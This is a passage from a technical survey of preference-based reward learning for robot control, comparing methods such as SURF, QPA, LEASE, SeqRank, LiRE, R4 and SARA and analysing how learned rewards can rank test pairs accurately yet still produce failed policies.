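QPA did best throughout, but SURF did worse than PEBBLE in six of the nine rows, including Cheetah and the walking Quadruped, where Park and colleagues had reported gains. SURF beat PEBBLE in all six of Hu and colleagues' further tests, which used different numbers of answers for some of the same robots. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points for PEBBLE and SURF on the door and drawer tasks, so five runs are too few to show which of the two is better. Still, the results suggest that SURF's advantage is less reliable than its paper implies.

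QPA's success seems to come more from asking about recent behaviour and training on it than from the extra crops. When Hu and colleagues added the components one at a time, those two were essential, while cropping helped on most tasks but not all. Using 100 crops per pair was not reliably better than using 20, which is what one would expect if the crops mostly repeat the same information.

QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah when the researchers themselves answered 100 preference queries. The scripted teacher for this task ranks behaviour only by forward speed, so it ranked a robot that slid forward while lying down above one that stood still. People generally made the opposite choice, and the robot trained on their answers moved more naturally. A reward model can therefore match a scripted teacher perfectly and still produce behaviour that people dislike.

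### Labelling bad behaviour before asking anyone

A reward model starts out with random predictions, so a person's first answers may only teach it that useless movements deserve low reward. Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with sub-optimal data pre-training (SDP). They collect 50,000 steps from a policy that acts at random, label every step with the lowest possible reward, and train the reward model to predict that reward. The agent also trains on this data and then acts for a while before the first question, so that the person sees behaviour that differs from the pre-training data.

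Unlike SURF's pseudo-labels, these labels don't come from the reward model, so its errors can't reinforce themselves in the same way. D-REX relied on a similar assumption when it ranked recordings of an idle player below everything else. The assumption fails if random behaviour is sometimes good, for example if a robot starts close to its goal and often reaches it by chance. Later answers can still correct the reward model, because pretraining sets only its starting point.

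Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-based methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, on nine simulated tasks. With equal numbers of scripted answers, SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations. Chance alone would produce fewer than four such improvements. SDP never made performance significantly worse. The experiments don't directly measure how many answers SDP saves.

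SDP also has some of the best evidence from human participants. Sixteen people used 40 or 48 comparisons to train simple simulated robots to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart. In each task, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on at least one of two measures. These tasks are much easier than walking, and Muslimani and Taylor chose them partly because they need few answers. They also surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested a method with people other than the researchers.

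### Generating better trajectories

The remaining two methods learn entirely from stored behaviour. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Flow to Better*, avoid predicting rewards for individual steps. They train a network to score complete trajectories, using the Bradley–Terry model and only 15 or 30 labelled pairs. The method then has four steps:

1. The network scores all the unlabelled trajectories.
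2. The algorithm sorts them by score into blocks, from worst to best.
3. A diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing random noise, learns to turn a trajectory from one block into a trajectory from the next block up.
4. The algorithm runs the best stored trajectories through this generator several times, and a policy learns to imitate the results.

The blocks provide many training pairs, so 1,000 trajectories in ten equal blocks would give 90,000 pairs from neighbouring blocks. Their labels are only as accurate as the network's scores. Sorting into blocks reduces the effect of small scoring errors, but there is no confidence filter. If the network has learned to score leaning highly, each pass through the generator could produce more leaning. Training the generator on real trajectories should keep the generated ones fairly realistic, but the method doesn't run them in the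 environment to check.

With 15 scripted labels, the method averaged 85.5 on six locomotion datasets, compared with 79.5 for the best other preference-based method and 90.3 for implicit Q-learning with the true reward. On five robot-arm tasks with 30 labels, its average success rate was 70%, compared with 37% for the best other preference-based method and 61% for implicit Q-learning with the true reward. The results are strong, but each label compared two complete attempts, so 15 labels can cover more behaviour than 100 comparisons of short clips. The main comparison also doesn't show how much the extra pairs contributed, because the method replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

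Zhang and colleagues argue that scoring complete trajectories is easier than predicting rewards for single steps. On one Hopper dataset, the correlation between trajectory scores and true returns was 0.99, compared with 0.94 between predicted and true rewards. This supports their argument, although the reward model was already quite accurate on that dataset.

### Generating pairs in a learned environment

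*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses stored behaviour to train a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The policy acts inside this model to produce new trajectories, and an ensemble of three reward models labels pairs of them. LEASE keeps a pair only if the average confidence is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the three models' probabilities are close together. If the models' probabilities that clip A is preferred are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.80, the average of 0.92 passes the 0.85 threshold, but LEASE discards the pair because the spread is too large.

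The second condition catches some mistakes that SURF's threshold would miss, but not those that all three models share. Training adds no new answers, so nothing outside the models can correct these shared mistakes. The filter also doesn't check whether the generated behaviour is physically possible. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the environment model could affect the reward model, and they suggest that future work check the quality of generated data.

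They compared results from 100 labels, with and without the generated pairs, against earlier results from 2,000 labels. The labels came from people for the locomotion tasks and from the true reward for the robot-hand tasks. Each score in the table is an average over six datasets. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, is another algorithm that learns from stored data.

| Algorithm and tasks | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and LEASE |
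|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, locomotion | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| CQL, robot hand | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Implicit Q-learning, locomotion | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Implicit Q-learning, robot hand | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The apparent twentyfold reduction in the human labels needed, shown in the first row, depends heavily on the algorithm that trains the policy. With implicit Q-learning on the same tasks, LEASE recovered only 1.2 of the 12.7 points lost by using fewer labels. More than two thirds of LEASE's gain in the first row also came from a single Walker dataset, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.

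Filtering the pseudo-labels mattered for the reward model. On two datasets, training on unfiltered pseudo-labels made its predictions less accurate than training on the 100 real labels alone, and compressed them into a narrow range. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that pseudo-labels can be harmful. But filtering improved the accuracy of the labels only modestly, from an average of 85.4% to 87.4% on three robot-hand tasks.

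LEASE scored nearly as well with 20 real labels as with 100. With CQL on the locomotion tasks, it averaged 63.6 with 20 labels and 64.4 with 100. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards in these datasets are simple enough to learn from a few labels. Shin and colleagues found that even a constant reward can do well on some stored data, so another explanation is that the policy may not need an accurate reward.

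## Ranked lists: more pairs from each human answer

SURF and LEASE get extra labels from a reward model's predictions, which may be wrong. An algorithm can also infer some labels without a model by assuming that preferences are *transitive*. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C, so the algorithm can add that pair without asking. T-REX relied on transitivity when it drew training pairs from a full ranking. Later methods try to build the ranking without asking about every pair.

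### Sorting eight trajectories

Eight trajectories make 28 pairs, but *binary insertion* can rank them with at most 17 questions. It places one trajectory at a time by comparing it with one near the middle of the current list, ruling out the half where it can't belong, and repeating with the other half. Longer lists give more pairs per question. A hundred trajectories make 4,950 pairs but take at most 573 questions.

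The table shows one run, with the trajectories numbered from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The person's only mistake is in the first answer, where they prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 8.

| New trajectory | Compared with | List afterwards, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 8 |
| 1 | 8 (wrong answer) | 8, 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4, 8, 1 |
| 5 | 8, 4 | 4, 5, 8, 1 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 2, 4, 5, 8, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 1 |
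| 6 | 4, 8, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 1 |
| 7 | 5, 8, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1 |

Fourteen of the 15 answers are right, but the worst trajectory ends up at the top. The algorithm never compares that trajectory again, so one mistake produces seven wrong pairs out of 28. If the 15 answers had labelled separate pairs, the same mistake would have produced only one wrong label.

On average, a derived label can be as accurate as a direct answer. Suppose A's return is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person orders each of these pairs correctly 73% of the time. When the two answers imply an order for A and C, that order is right 88% of the time, exactly as often as if the person had compared A and C directly. However, errors in derived labels tend to occur together.

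Derived pairs don't rule out any reward functions that the direct answers allow. They only change how strongly training adjusts each predicted return, which matters when the model can't fit every answer or training stops early.

### SeqRank: one question per new clip

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which collects one human comparison for each new clip and infers any other preferences that follow from the answers, without fully sorting the clips. *Sequential comparison* pairs the new clip with the previous one, while *root comparison* pairs it with the best clip so far.

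Suppose ten clips arrive with returns of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both versions need nine human answers. Sequential comparison derives extra pairs only while returns keep rising or keep falling. The run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six pairs from three answers, but knowing that 5 beats both 2 and 1 doesn't show which of those two is better. The total is 15 pairs. Root comparison derives extra pairs when a clip beats the previous best, because that clip must also beat every earlier one. When 10 beats 9, one answer gives nine pairs. The total is 26 pairs.

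This order suits root comparison because the best clips come last. For long series in random order, sequential comparison yields an average of about 1.39 pairs per answer and root comparison yields 2. If the best clip comes first, root comparison adds no pairs beyond the human answers.

Hwang and colleagues added both versions to an existing preference-based method and tested them with scripted teachers on 11 simulated tasks. Every method received the same number of answers on a given task, from 200 to 40,000 depending on the task. The table averages their results from ten training runs per task.

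| Tasks | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five walking, running and hopping tasks, return | 409 | 452 | 528 |
| Six robot-arm tasks, success rate | 65.7% | 66.5% | 82.1% |

Root comparison did best on every task, but more than 60% of its gain in the first row comes from one four-legged robot, whose return rose from 354 to 729 with a standard deviation of 274. Sequential comparison should also have produced more pairs than separate questions did, yet it hardly helped the robot arm. Root comparison may therefore work partly because every question includes the best clip so far, which focuses the answers on good behaviour. Training on root comparison's direct answers alone would test this.

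Thirty-five people also trained the simulated Cheetah. Five trained it from scratch with 200 answers, and root comparison improved the average reward by 47.7% over separate pairs, though five people are too few for a precise estimate. The other 30 used 20 answers each to fine-tune models that had already learned from simulated answers. Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 for root comparison, 3.00 for sequential comparison and 2.20 for separate pairs, and said that comparing clips with their favourite was convenient. One of the two clips is already familiar, so the person has less to watch and remember.

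In a block-placing task on a real robot arm, 800 answers led to a success rate of 50.5% with root comparison and 34.4% with separate pairs.

### LiRE: sorting the clips completely

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces LiRE, which builds full rankings of stored clips by binary insertion. To place each new clip, an annotator answers ordinary comparison questions. If the annotator judges two clips equal, the new clip joins the other clip's group and the search ends. LiRE starts a new list after 100 answers and trains a reward model on all the pairs within each list.

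In the experiments, 100 answers placed about 47 clips in nine groups, which gave about 11 pairs per answer, including ties. Much of this efficiency comes from the ties. Without them, 100 answers might place only 26 clips and give about three pairs per answer.

But ties aren't always transitive. If a judge can't see differences in return smaller than 12.5, a clip with a return of 110 ties with clips that have returns of 100 and 120. LiRE may then put all three in one group, although the judge could see that the 120 clip is better than the 100 clip.

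Choi and colleagues argue that a list also contains information about the strength of preferences. Separate questions rarely use the same clip twice, so "A beats B" and "C beats D" don't show which win was larger. If a list ranks A above B above C, then A must beat C by more than it beats B, because the reward model has to give each clip a single return that fits all its comparisons. But the list doesn't show whether A beats B by more than B beats C, and the information about strength comes from comparing B with both A and C, not from the derived pair (A over C).

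LiRE also changes the loss. It keeps all rewards positive and uses

P(A preferred to B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B)),

so the probability depends on the ratio of the returns instead of their difference. If each clip in a series has a two-thirds chance of beating the one below it, the returns might be 1, 2, 4 and 8. The standard model would space them evenly, for example 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The new formula therefore spreads out the best clips, which may help the policy distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour. A loss that considers ten clips at once did worse on average than this pairwise one, with success rates of 67.0% and 74.8% for 500 answers.

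### What the lists contributed

The table shows the effects of the lists and the loss separately. It gives average success rates on eight robot-arm tasks with 500 scripted answers. A pass is one round of training on the preference data.

| Training of the reward model | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss, 300 passes | 40.4% | 45.9% |
| Ratio loss, 300 passes | 53.7% | 74.8% |
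| Standard loss, 5,000 passes | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Ratio loss, 5,000 passes | – | 81.0% |

The true reward led to 86.1% success and a reward of zero everywhere led to 10.3%, so the reward matters on these datasets, unlike on some of the standard ones that Shin and colleagues examined.

Lists added only 5.5 percentage points with the standard loss and short training, but 21 with the ratio loss and 18 with longer training. Equal numbers of passes over the data may not mean equal training, however, because Choi and colleagues trained on batches of 512 pairs. A pass over 500 separate pairs takes one update, while a pass over all the derived pairs, roughly 5,700, would take about 12. Some of the gain attributed to lists could therefore come from extra updates. A comparison with equal numbers of updates would settle this.

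LiRE with 200 answers also beat separate pairs with 1,000, by 66.1% to 43.8%. But LiRE used the ratio loss and the separate pairs used the standard one, so this doesn't show that lists cut the number of answers needed fivefold. A fairer test used the ratio loss and 500 answers throughout, and varied only the length of the lists. As the answers allotted to each list rose from one to 500, the success rate rose from 36.9% to 77.7% for pressing a button and from 70.2% to 99.3% for pulling a lever.

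Random mistakes did little harm to LiRE. When Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the clear preferences at random on two tasks, LiRE lost less performance than training on separate pairs did. With 30% noise, a policy trained with LiRE still pulled the lever more reliably than one trained on separate pairs without noise. Several answers contribute to each clip's position, and a misplaced clip can still be ordered correctly relative to many others. This test is harsher than T-REX's, which swapped only neighbours in the ranking. However, errors from a consistent bias don't partly cancel out as random mistakes do.

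The only human test used 200 answers per method on one button-pressing task. LiRE succeeded 90.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for SeqRank and 43.3% for separate pairs, all with the ratio loss. One of the paper's authors gave all the answers, so the result is weak evidence about less consistent judges.

### R4: ratings instead of comparisons

A person can also rate each clip separately, for instance as bad, neutral or good. Every clip with a higher rating is then preferred to every clip with a lower one. A hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes give 4,000 pairs in which one clip is preferred. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) converts human ratings into pairs this way and discards pairs with equal ratings.

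Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train on the ratings directly. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), repeats four steps:

1. It draws one clip from each rating class.
2. The reward model predicts the clips' returns.
3. The algorithm ranks those returns, with 0 for the lowest.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce the average squared difference between rank and rating.

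If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps and provide no gradient for training, so R4 uses *soft ranks* that change gradually with the predicted returns.

An earlier rating method, rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), sets fixed boundaries between classes and pulls every return in a class towards the same value. R4 lets returns vary within a class and, unlike the ranking game's L_k loss, doesn't force the classes to be evenly spaced.

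Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss is zero for exactly those reward functions that order every pair of differently rated clips correctly. The proof assumes error-free ratings, a reward model that can represent the person's true reward, and exact ranks, although a second theorem allows small errors in the ranks. Many reward functions give the same order, so a loss of zero doesn't mean that R4 has found the person's true reward. In a simplified analysis of noisy ratings, the loss favours each clip's average rating, so the order stays correct if better clips still get higher ratings on average.

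The main tests compared R4 with RbRL, PEBBLE, SURF and QPA on six simulated robot tasks, with scripted teachers and five runs each. R4 reached significantly higher final returns than every other method on four tasks and learned significantly faster on three. The budget counted one rating as one comparison, so R4's teacher judged half as many clips. But a five-level rating can carry up to 2.3 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two clips. The scripted teacher also applied exact thresholds to the true return, which a person can't do. These results support combining ratings with R4's loss but don't show how much each contributes.

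In a study with eight people, R4 did much better than RbRL from 100 ratings per participant, with an average final return of 1,410 against 724 on Hopper and −27.7 against −44.6 on a reaching task. Participants reported a low workload for rating, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so it doesn't show that human ratings work better than human preferences or take less effort.

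They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class. R4 draws from every class at each step, so a clip alone in its class appears in every update, and a mistake in its rating could do disproportionate harm.

### When a list is worth its cost

With 500 answers, LiRE's sorting covers about 237 clips, while separate questions cover 1,000. A list therefore suits clips that differ mainly in how well they do the same thing. Separate pairs may be better when the data contain many kinds of behaviour, because the reward model must be trained on examples of each. In LiRE's experiments, one task in which the arm sweeps an object may be such a case. With 1,000 answers and the ratio loss, SeqRank succeeded 94.3% of the time on that task and LiRE 75.9%, although LiRE had the higher average over all eight tasks.

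Ties reduce the number of answers needed to build a list, but too many make the list uninformative. When Choi and colleagues made the scripted teacher label more clips as equal, LiRE's advantage shrank, and on the button task it almost disappeared. If a judge can distinguish only two or three levels of quality, ranking has little advantage over rating.

Lists also hide inconsistent judgements. If a person prefers A to B for speed, B to C for smoothness and C to A for safety, no single order fits all three preferences. With insertion, the person may be asked only two of those questions, and the answer derived for the third will be wrong. Using some answers to check derived pairs would reveal such cycles, as well as mistakes like the one in the first table.

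The questions also have to come one after another, because each depends on the last answer. This matters little when one person is labelling stored clips, but it holds back a team, whose members could label separate pairs or give ratings at the same time. Short lists are a compromise, because a list of five still gives ten pairs and different people can rank different lists in parallel. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, experts watched videos of cars in groups of three to five and ranked each group from most aggressive to most timid.

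## When a reward fits the rankings and still produces bad behaviour

More preference pairs usually make a reward model better at predicting which of two clips a person will prefer, but that accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that ordered more than 90% of unseen pairs correctly, yet policies trained on those models often failed at the task. They call this *reward misidentification*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a closely related problem, *reward confusion*, in which a reward model relies on features that only happen to accompany good behaviour.

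### Accurate reward models, failed policies

The main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

Tien and colleagues generated trajectories by adding noise to a policy, as D-REX does, but they started from an expert policy and labelled every pair by true return, so all the labels were correct. The data also included the expert's own behaviour. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which make 52,326 pairs. They tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained a policy with that reward model for a million steps.

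| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Predicted return, policy trained on learned reward | Predicted return, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that, in each task, the reward model predicted a higher return for the failed policy than for the successful one, so better optimisation of the learned reward would not have helped.

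More data of the same kind raised success in Feeding from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with 52,326. In Reacher, success rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, while the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

### Rewarding what accompanies success

In Feeding, nearly all the trajectories approach the mouth from the front. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to the signed difference between their positions, so the learned reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth. A simplified version with one coordinate shows the effect.

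| Spoon position | 30 cm in front | 10 cm in front | At the mouth | 20 cm behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −30 | −10 | 0 | −20 |
| Learned reward | −30 | −10 | 0 | +20 |

The two rewards agree on every comparison between positions in front of the face, so the learned reward has 100% accuracy on test pairs from the same source as the training pairs. But a policy that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon behind the person's head, where the two rewards disagree.

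Reacher failed because the reward model rewarded joint speed, which has no effect on the true reward. In the training data, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose that weight is 0.1 and speeds in the data never exceed 5. Speed then adds at most 0.5 to the reward and rarely changes which trajectory ranks higher. But a policy that spins the arm at a speed of 100 gets 10, which can easily outweigh the penalty for missing the target. The trained arm folded up and spun. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but its training data contained few states with such fast spinning.

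HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 or more pairs, the reward model scored the policy trained on the true reward about the same as, or higher than, the policy trained on the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly. This fits T-REX's good results on the same robot and suggests that benchmarks based on running understate the problem.

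### What made it worse

Removing the joint angles, speeds and other irrelevant inputs from Reacher's reward model greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put them back. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses.

A learned reward can produce bad behaviour when the reward model lacks a relevant input. When the reward model for Feeding couldn't observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and the success rate was 4.0%. When it could observe the food, the success rate was 97.3%. The rate in the main experiment was only 60.3%, probably because the network was smaller. Feeding with the largest dataset was the only case in which larger networks steadily helped.

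A successful scratch requires touching the right spot, moving along the skin and limiting force, all at once. The reward model received all this information but never learned the combination, even with more data and a larger network. Adding a single input that indicated a successful scratch greatly improved performance.

Tien and colleagues also simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One sampled its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, one gave earlier rewards less weight, one reversed 10% of its answers at random, and one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Policy performance fell sharply, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed high. The judge that skipped poor pairs made no mistakes, so in that case the damage came from missing comparisons. In one test with the Bradley–Terry judge, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, but adding more labels at the same error rate made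 the policy worse.

The learned reward's distance from the true reward helps explain this. EPIC measures that distance, ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. On the training states in Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states visited during policy training it was farther away (0.164 against 0.130). Picking the reward model with the best test score would therefore have meant picking the worse one for training a policy.

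### A counterexample with only three actions

The reward models above were wrong mainly where data were scarce. Kim and colleagues constructed an example in which the reward that maximises the T-REX likelihood is wrong even though the demonstrations cover every possible action and every label is correct.

The task is a single choice between three actions. The true reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the others. There are four demonstrators:

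- A good one always takes the first action.
- Two middling ones take the first action with a small probability ρ and otherwise take the second.
- A bad one always takes the third.

The data contain three comparisons, in which the good demonstrator and each middling one beat the bad one. Nobody compares the good demonstrator with the middling ones. The learned rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Each demonstrator's score is its expected reward, so the probability of the three labels is

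σ(ρr₁ + (1 − ρ)r₂ − r₃)² × σ(r₁ − r₃),

where σ is the logistic function. A higher r₃ lowers every factor, so the best fit sets it to 0. That leaves r₁ and r₂ to share a total of 1. Raising r₂ helps with two comparisons, while raising r₁ helps mainly with one. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.01.

| Rewards for the three actions | Middling beats bad (each) | Good beats bad | All three labels |
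|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (true) | 0.502 | 0.731 | 0.185 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.241 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.729 | 0.500 | 0.266 |

The reward in the last row is the best possible fit. A policy trained on that reward always takes the second action and earns 0 instead of 1, the largest loss possible in this task. The same reward is the best fit for any ρ up to about 5%. At 10%, the best fit is about 0.07, 0.93 and 0, which still leads to the wrong action.

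Kim and colleagues conclude that the counterexample also applies to D-REX because it fits its reward with the same likelihood. The counterexample does apply to the loss function, but D-REX would not normally produce such data. D-REX compares runs at every pair of noise levels, so it would also compare the good and middling behaviour if they came from different levels. Adding the two missing comparisons, with the good demonstrator preferred in both, makes the true reward of 1, 0 and 0 the best fit.

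The example also depends on the rule that rewards add up to 1, which forces a trade-off between the first two actions. If each reward only had to lie between 0 and 1, the best fit would be 1, 1 and 0, which rates the first two actions equally rather than favouring the wrong one. The rewards from T-REX's neural network don't have a fixed total. The wrong reward in the example is also easy to detect, because it predicts a tie between the good and bad demonstrators, whereas the reward models in Reacher and Feeding passed their tests.

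The counterexample therefore proves that correct labels and a maximum-likelihood fit don't guarantee a good reward. It doesn't show how often such a fit produces a bad reward with full rankings, many trajectories and a neural network.

### Limits on how bad each demonstrator can be

Kim and colleagues instead use the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the best policy by no more than a stated limit. In the example, the limits are 0 for the good demonstrator, 1 − ρ for the middling ones and 1 for the bad one. The limit of 0 means that no action can earn more than the first, which rules out the rewards 0, 1 and 0. But it also gives the algorithm the information that the good demonstrator is optimal, which was not in the three comparisons.

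The method doesn't generally need an optimal demonstrator. Suppose one demonstrator takes the best action 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. The first recovery theorem then guarantees that, under any reward left in the set, the true reward's best policy falls at most 0.03 short of the highest possible return, which is itself at most 1. A second theorem covers demonstrators who are all far from optimal, as long as their limits are tight enough and their behaviour varied enough to exclude every seriously wrong reward. The algorithm excludes constant rewards by picking the remaining reward that most separates the demonstrators' average return from that of a weak baseline, such as a random policy.

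They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the best policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

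In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. The model scored the correct sequence higher than a nearly correct one 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method.

Kim and colleagues give no numbers for a ranking method in either experiment. They state only that it did worse on the grid and needs strict rankings, which their data lacked. The evidence that feasible sets beat rankings is therefore theoretical. The limits are also hard to know in practice, and they exclude the true reward if they are too strict and very little if they are too loose. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance.

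### Learning from a set of preferred clips

Wrong labels are a separate problem from poor coverage. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong label changes the reward most when the model was confidently right. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, avoid this by ignoring which clip beat which. Their method, SARA, has four steps:

1. It puts all the winning clips in one set and all the losing clips in another. Tied clips go in both.
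2. A neural network turns each clip into a vector. The algorithm splits each set randomly in half, and a second network summarises each half as a single vector.
3. Training makes the two winning summaries similar to each other and different from the losing ones. The algorithm draws new halves in every pass over the data.
4. The summary of all the winning clips becomes a fixed reference. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between this reference and the trajectory so far, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

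A mislabelled clip is then one of many in its set. If it has little in common with the others, the second network can learn to give it little weight.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on stored data with between 100 and 500 human-labelled pairs per dataset, and randomly reversed 10%, 20% or 40% of the clear preferences. They compared it with Preference Transformer, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward with a similar network; a version of Preference Transformer that drops the worst-fitting pairs, up to 30% of the total; and DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. The table averages each method's normalised scores over six datasets, with eight training runs each.

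| Labels reversed | SARA | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer, worst-fitting pairs dropped | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.8 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 |
| 10% | 78.0 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 77.7 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 |
| 40% | 70.7 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 51.7 |

With up to 10% of labels reversed, SARA barely outperformed Preference Transformer. A clear advantage appears at 20%, but nearly four fifths of Preference Transformer's drop in performance between 0% and 20% came from two Hopper datasets where results varied widely between runs. Rajaram and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over each rival across 24 combinations of dataset and noise level. Their test treats these combinations as independent, but each dataset appears four times, so the test probably overstates the certainty of the result.

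Policy scores on these datasets are also weak evidence of the reward's quality. On one Walker dataset with 40% of labels reversed, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.14 with the true rewards, but its policy scored 93.7. SARA's rewards had a correlation of 0.51, and its policy scored 109.0. A policy that stays close to good stored behaviour can score well even with a bad reward, as Shin and colleagues showed with constant rewards. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, the policy could move far from the data, which may explain why fewer than 3% wrong labels did so much damage.

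SARA was not tested for that kind of failure. Randomly reversed labels don't create a misleading pattern, but a feature shared by most of the winning clips would become part of SARA's reference. If every winning clip shows the spoon moving in the same direction, SARA has no more basis than T-REX for penalising moving it too far.

### Why more pairs from the same trajectories don't help

In the feeding example, the missing evidence is that a spoon behind the head is worse than one at the mouth. No amount of processing the existing trajectories can supply it:

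- Cropping and re-pairing clips produce only positions that are already in the data.
- Averaging two positions in front of the face gives another position in front of the face.
- Transitivity adds comparisons between the same clips.
- Pseudo-labels come from the reward model, so if a generated trajectory does pass behind the head, the model will label it as better.

Interpolation can reach new states between two trajectories, but its labels are assumptions, as the example of the robot and the pillar showed.

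Another option is to keep the policy close to the data. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the training data from the policy's behaviour, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the behaviour looked unlike the data. Performance got even worse, because the policy learned to exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the reward. They didn't update the classifier during training, so a penalty that adapts to the policy might work better.

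### Asking about the current policy

If the policy moves the spoon behind the head, a person can compare that clip with a successful one. A preference for the successful clip contradicts the signed-difference reward, which even thousands of comparisons between clips with the spoon in front of the face can't do.

Adding comparisons of the trained policy's behaviour doesn't always fix the problem quickly. In what they call a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues started with a misidentified reward and the policy trained on it. In each round, they sampled ten trajectories from the policy, labelled every pair among them and every pair combining one of them with one from the original data, and updated the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model still predicted preferences accurately and the policy still performed poorly. One possible explanation is that correcting one error only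 led the policy to another. Starting from a bad reward may also be harder than collecting comparisons from the beginning, as Christiano and colleagues did.

### Keeping an expert above the learner

Tien and colleagues' datasets already contained expert trajectories, and the reward models still preferred the failed policies, so including an expert demonstration in a fixed ranking isn't enough. The ranking game also ranks the learner's latest behaviour below the expert in every round. If the learner moves the spoon behind the head and the expert never does, those states get a target of 0 without anyone labelling them. Nobody has tested this on the three tasks above.

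### Keeping several rewards in play

Bayesian REX, or B-REX, can reveal that evidence is missing, though it doesn't supply that evidence. Brown and colleagues first train a network to compress each game screen into a short list of features, without using the ranking for the reward weights. They then freeze the network and write the reward as a weighted sum of those features, w·φ(s). A sampling algorithm repeatedly proposes a small change to w and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new weights fit the ranking, so weights that fit well appear more often in the sample.

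The algorithm sums the features of each demonstration in advance, so evaluating each proposed set of weights takes one dot product per demonstration and no environment steps. A laptop can therefore draw 100,000 samples in five minutes.

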